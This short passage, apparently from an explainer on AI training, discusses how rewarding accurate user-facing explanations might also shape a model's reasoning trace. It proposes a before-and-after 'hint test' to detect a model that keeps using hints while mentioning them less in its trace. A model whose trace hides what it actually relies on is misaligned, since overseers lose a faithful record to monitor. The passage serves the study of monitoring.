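A developer who wants both accurate explanations and a trace worth monitoring could reward checked claims only in the explanation shown to the user, not in the trace. Because the same model writes both, habits from one might still carry over to the other. Running the hint test before and after training would help to detect this. If the model followed hints as often as before but mentioned them less in its trace, the trace would have become a less reliable record of what the model was doing.
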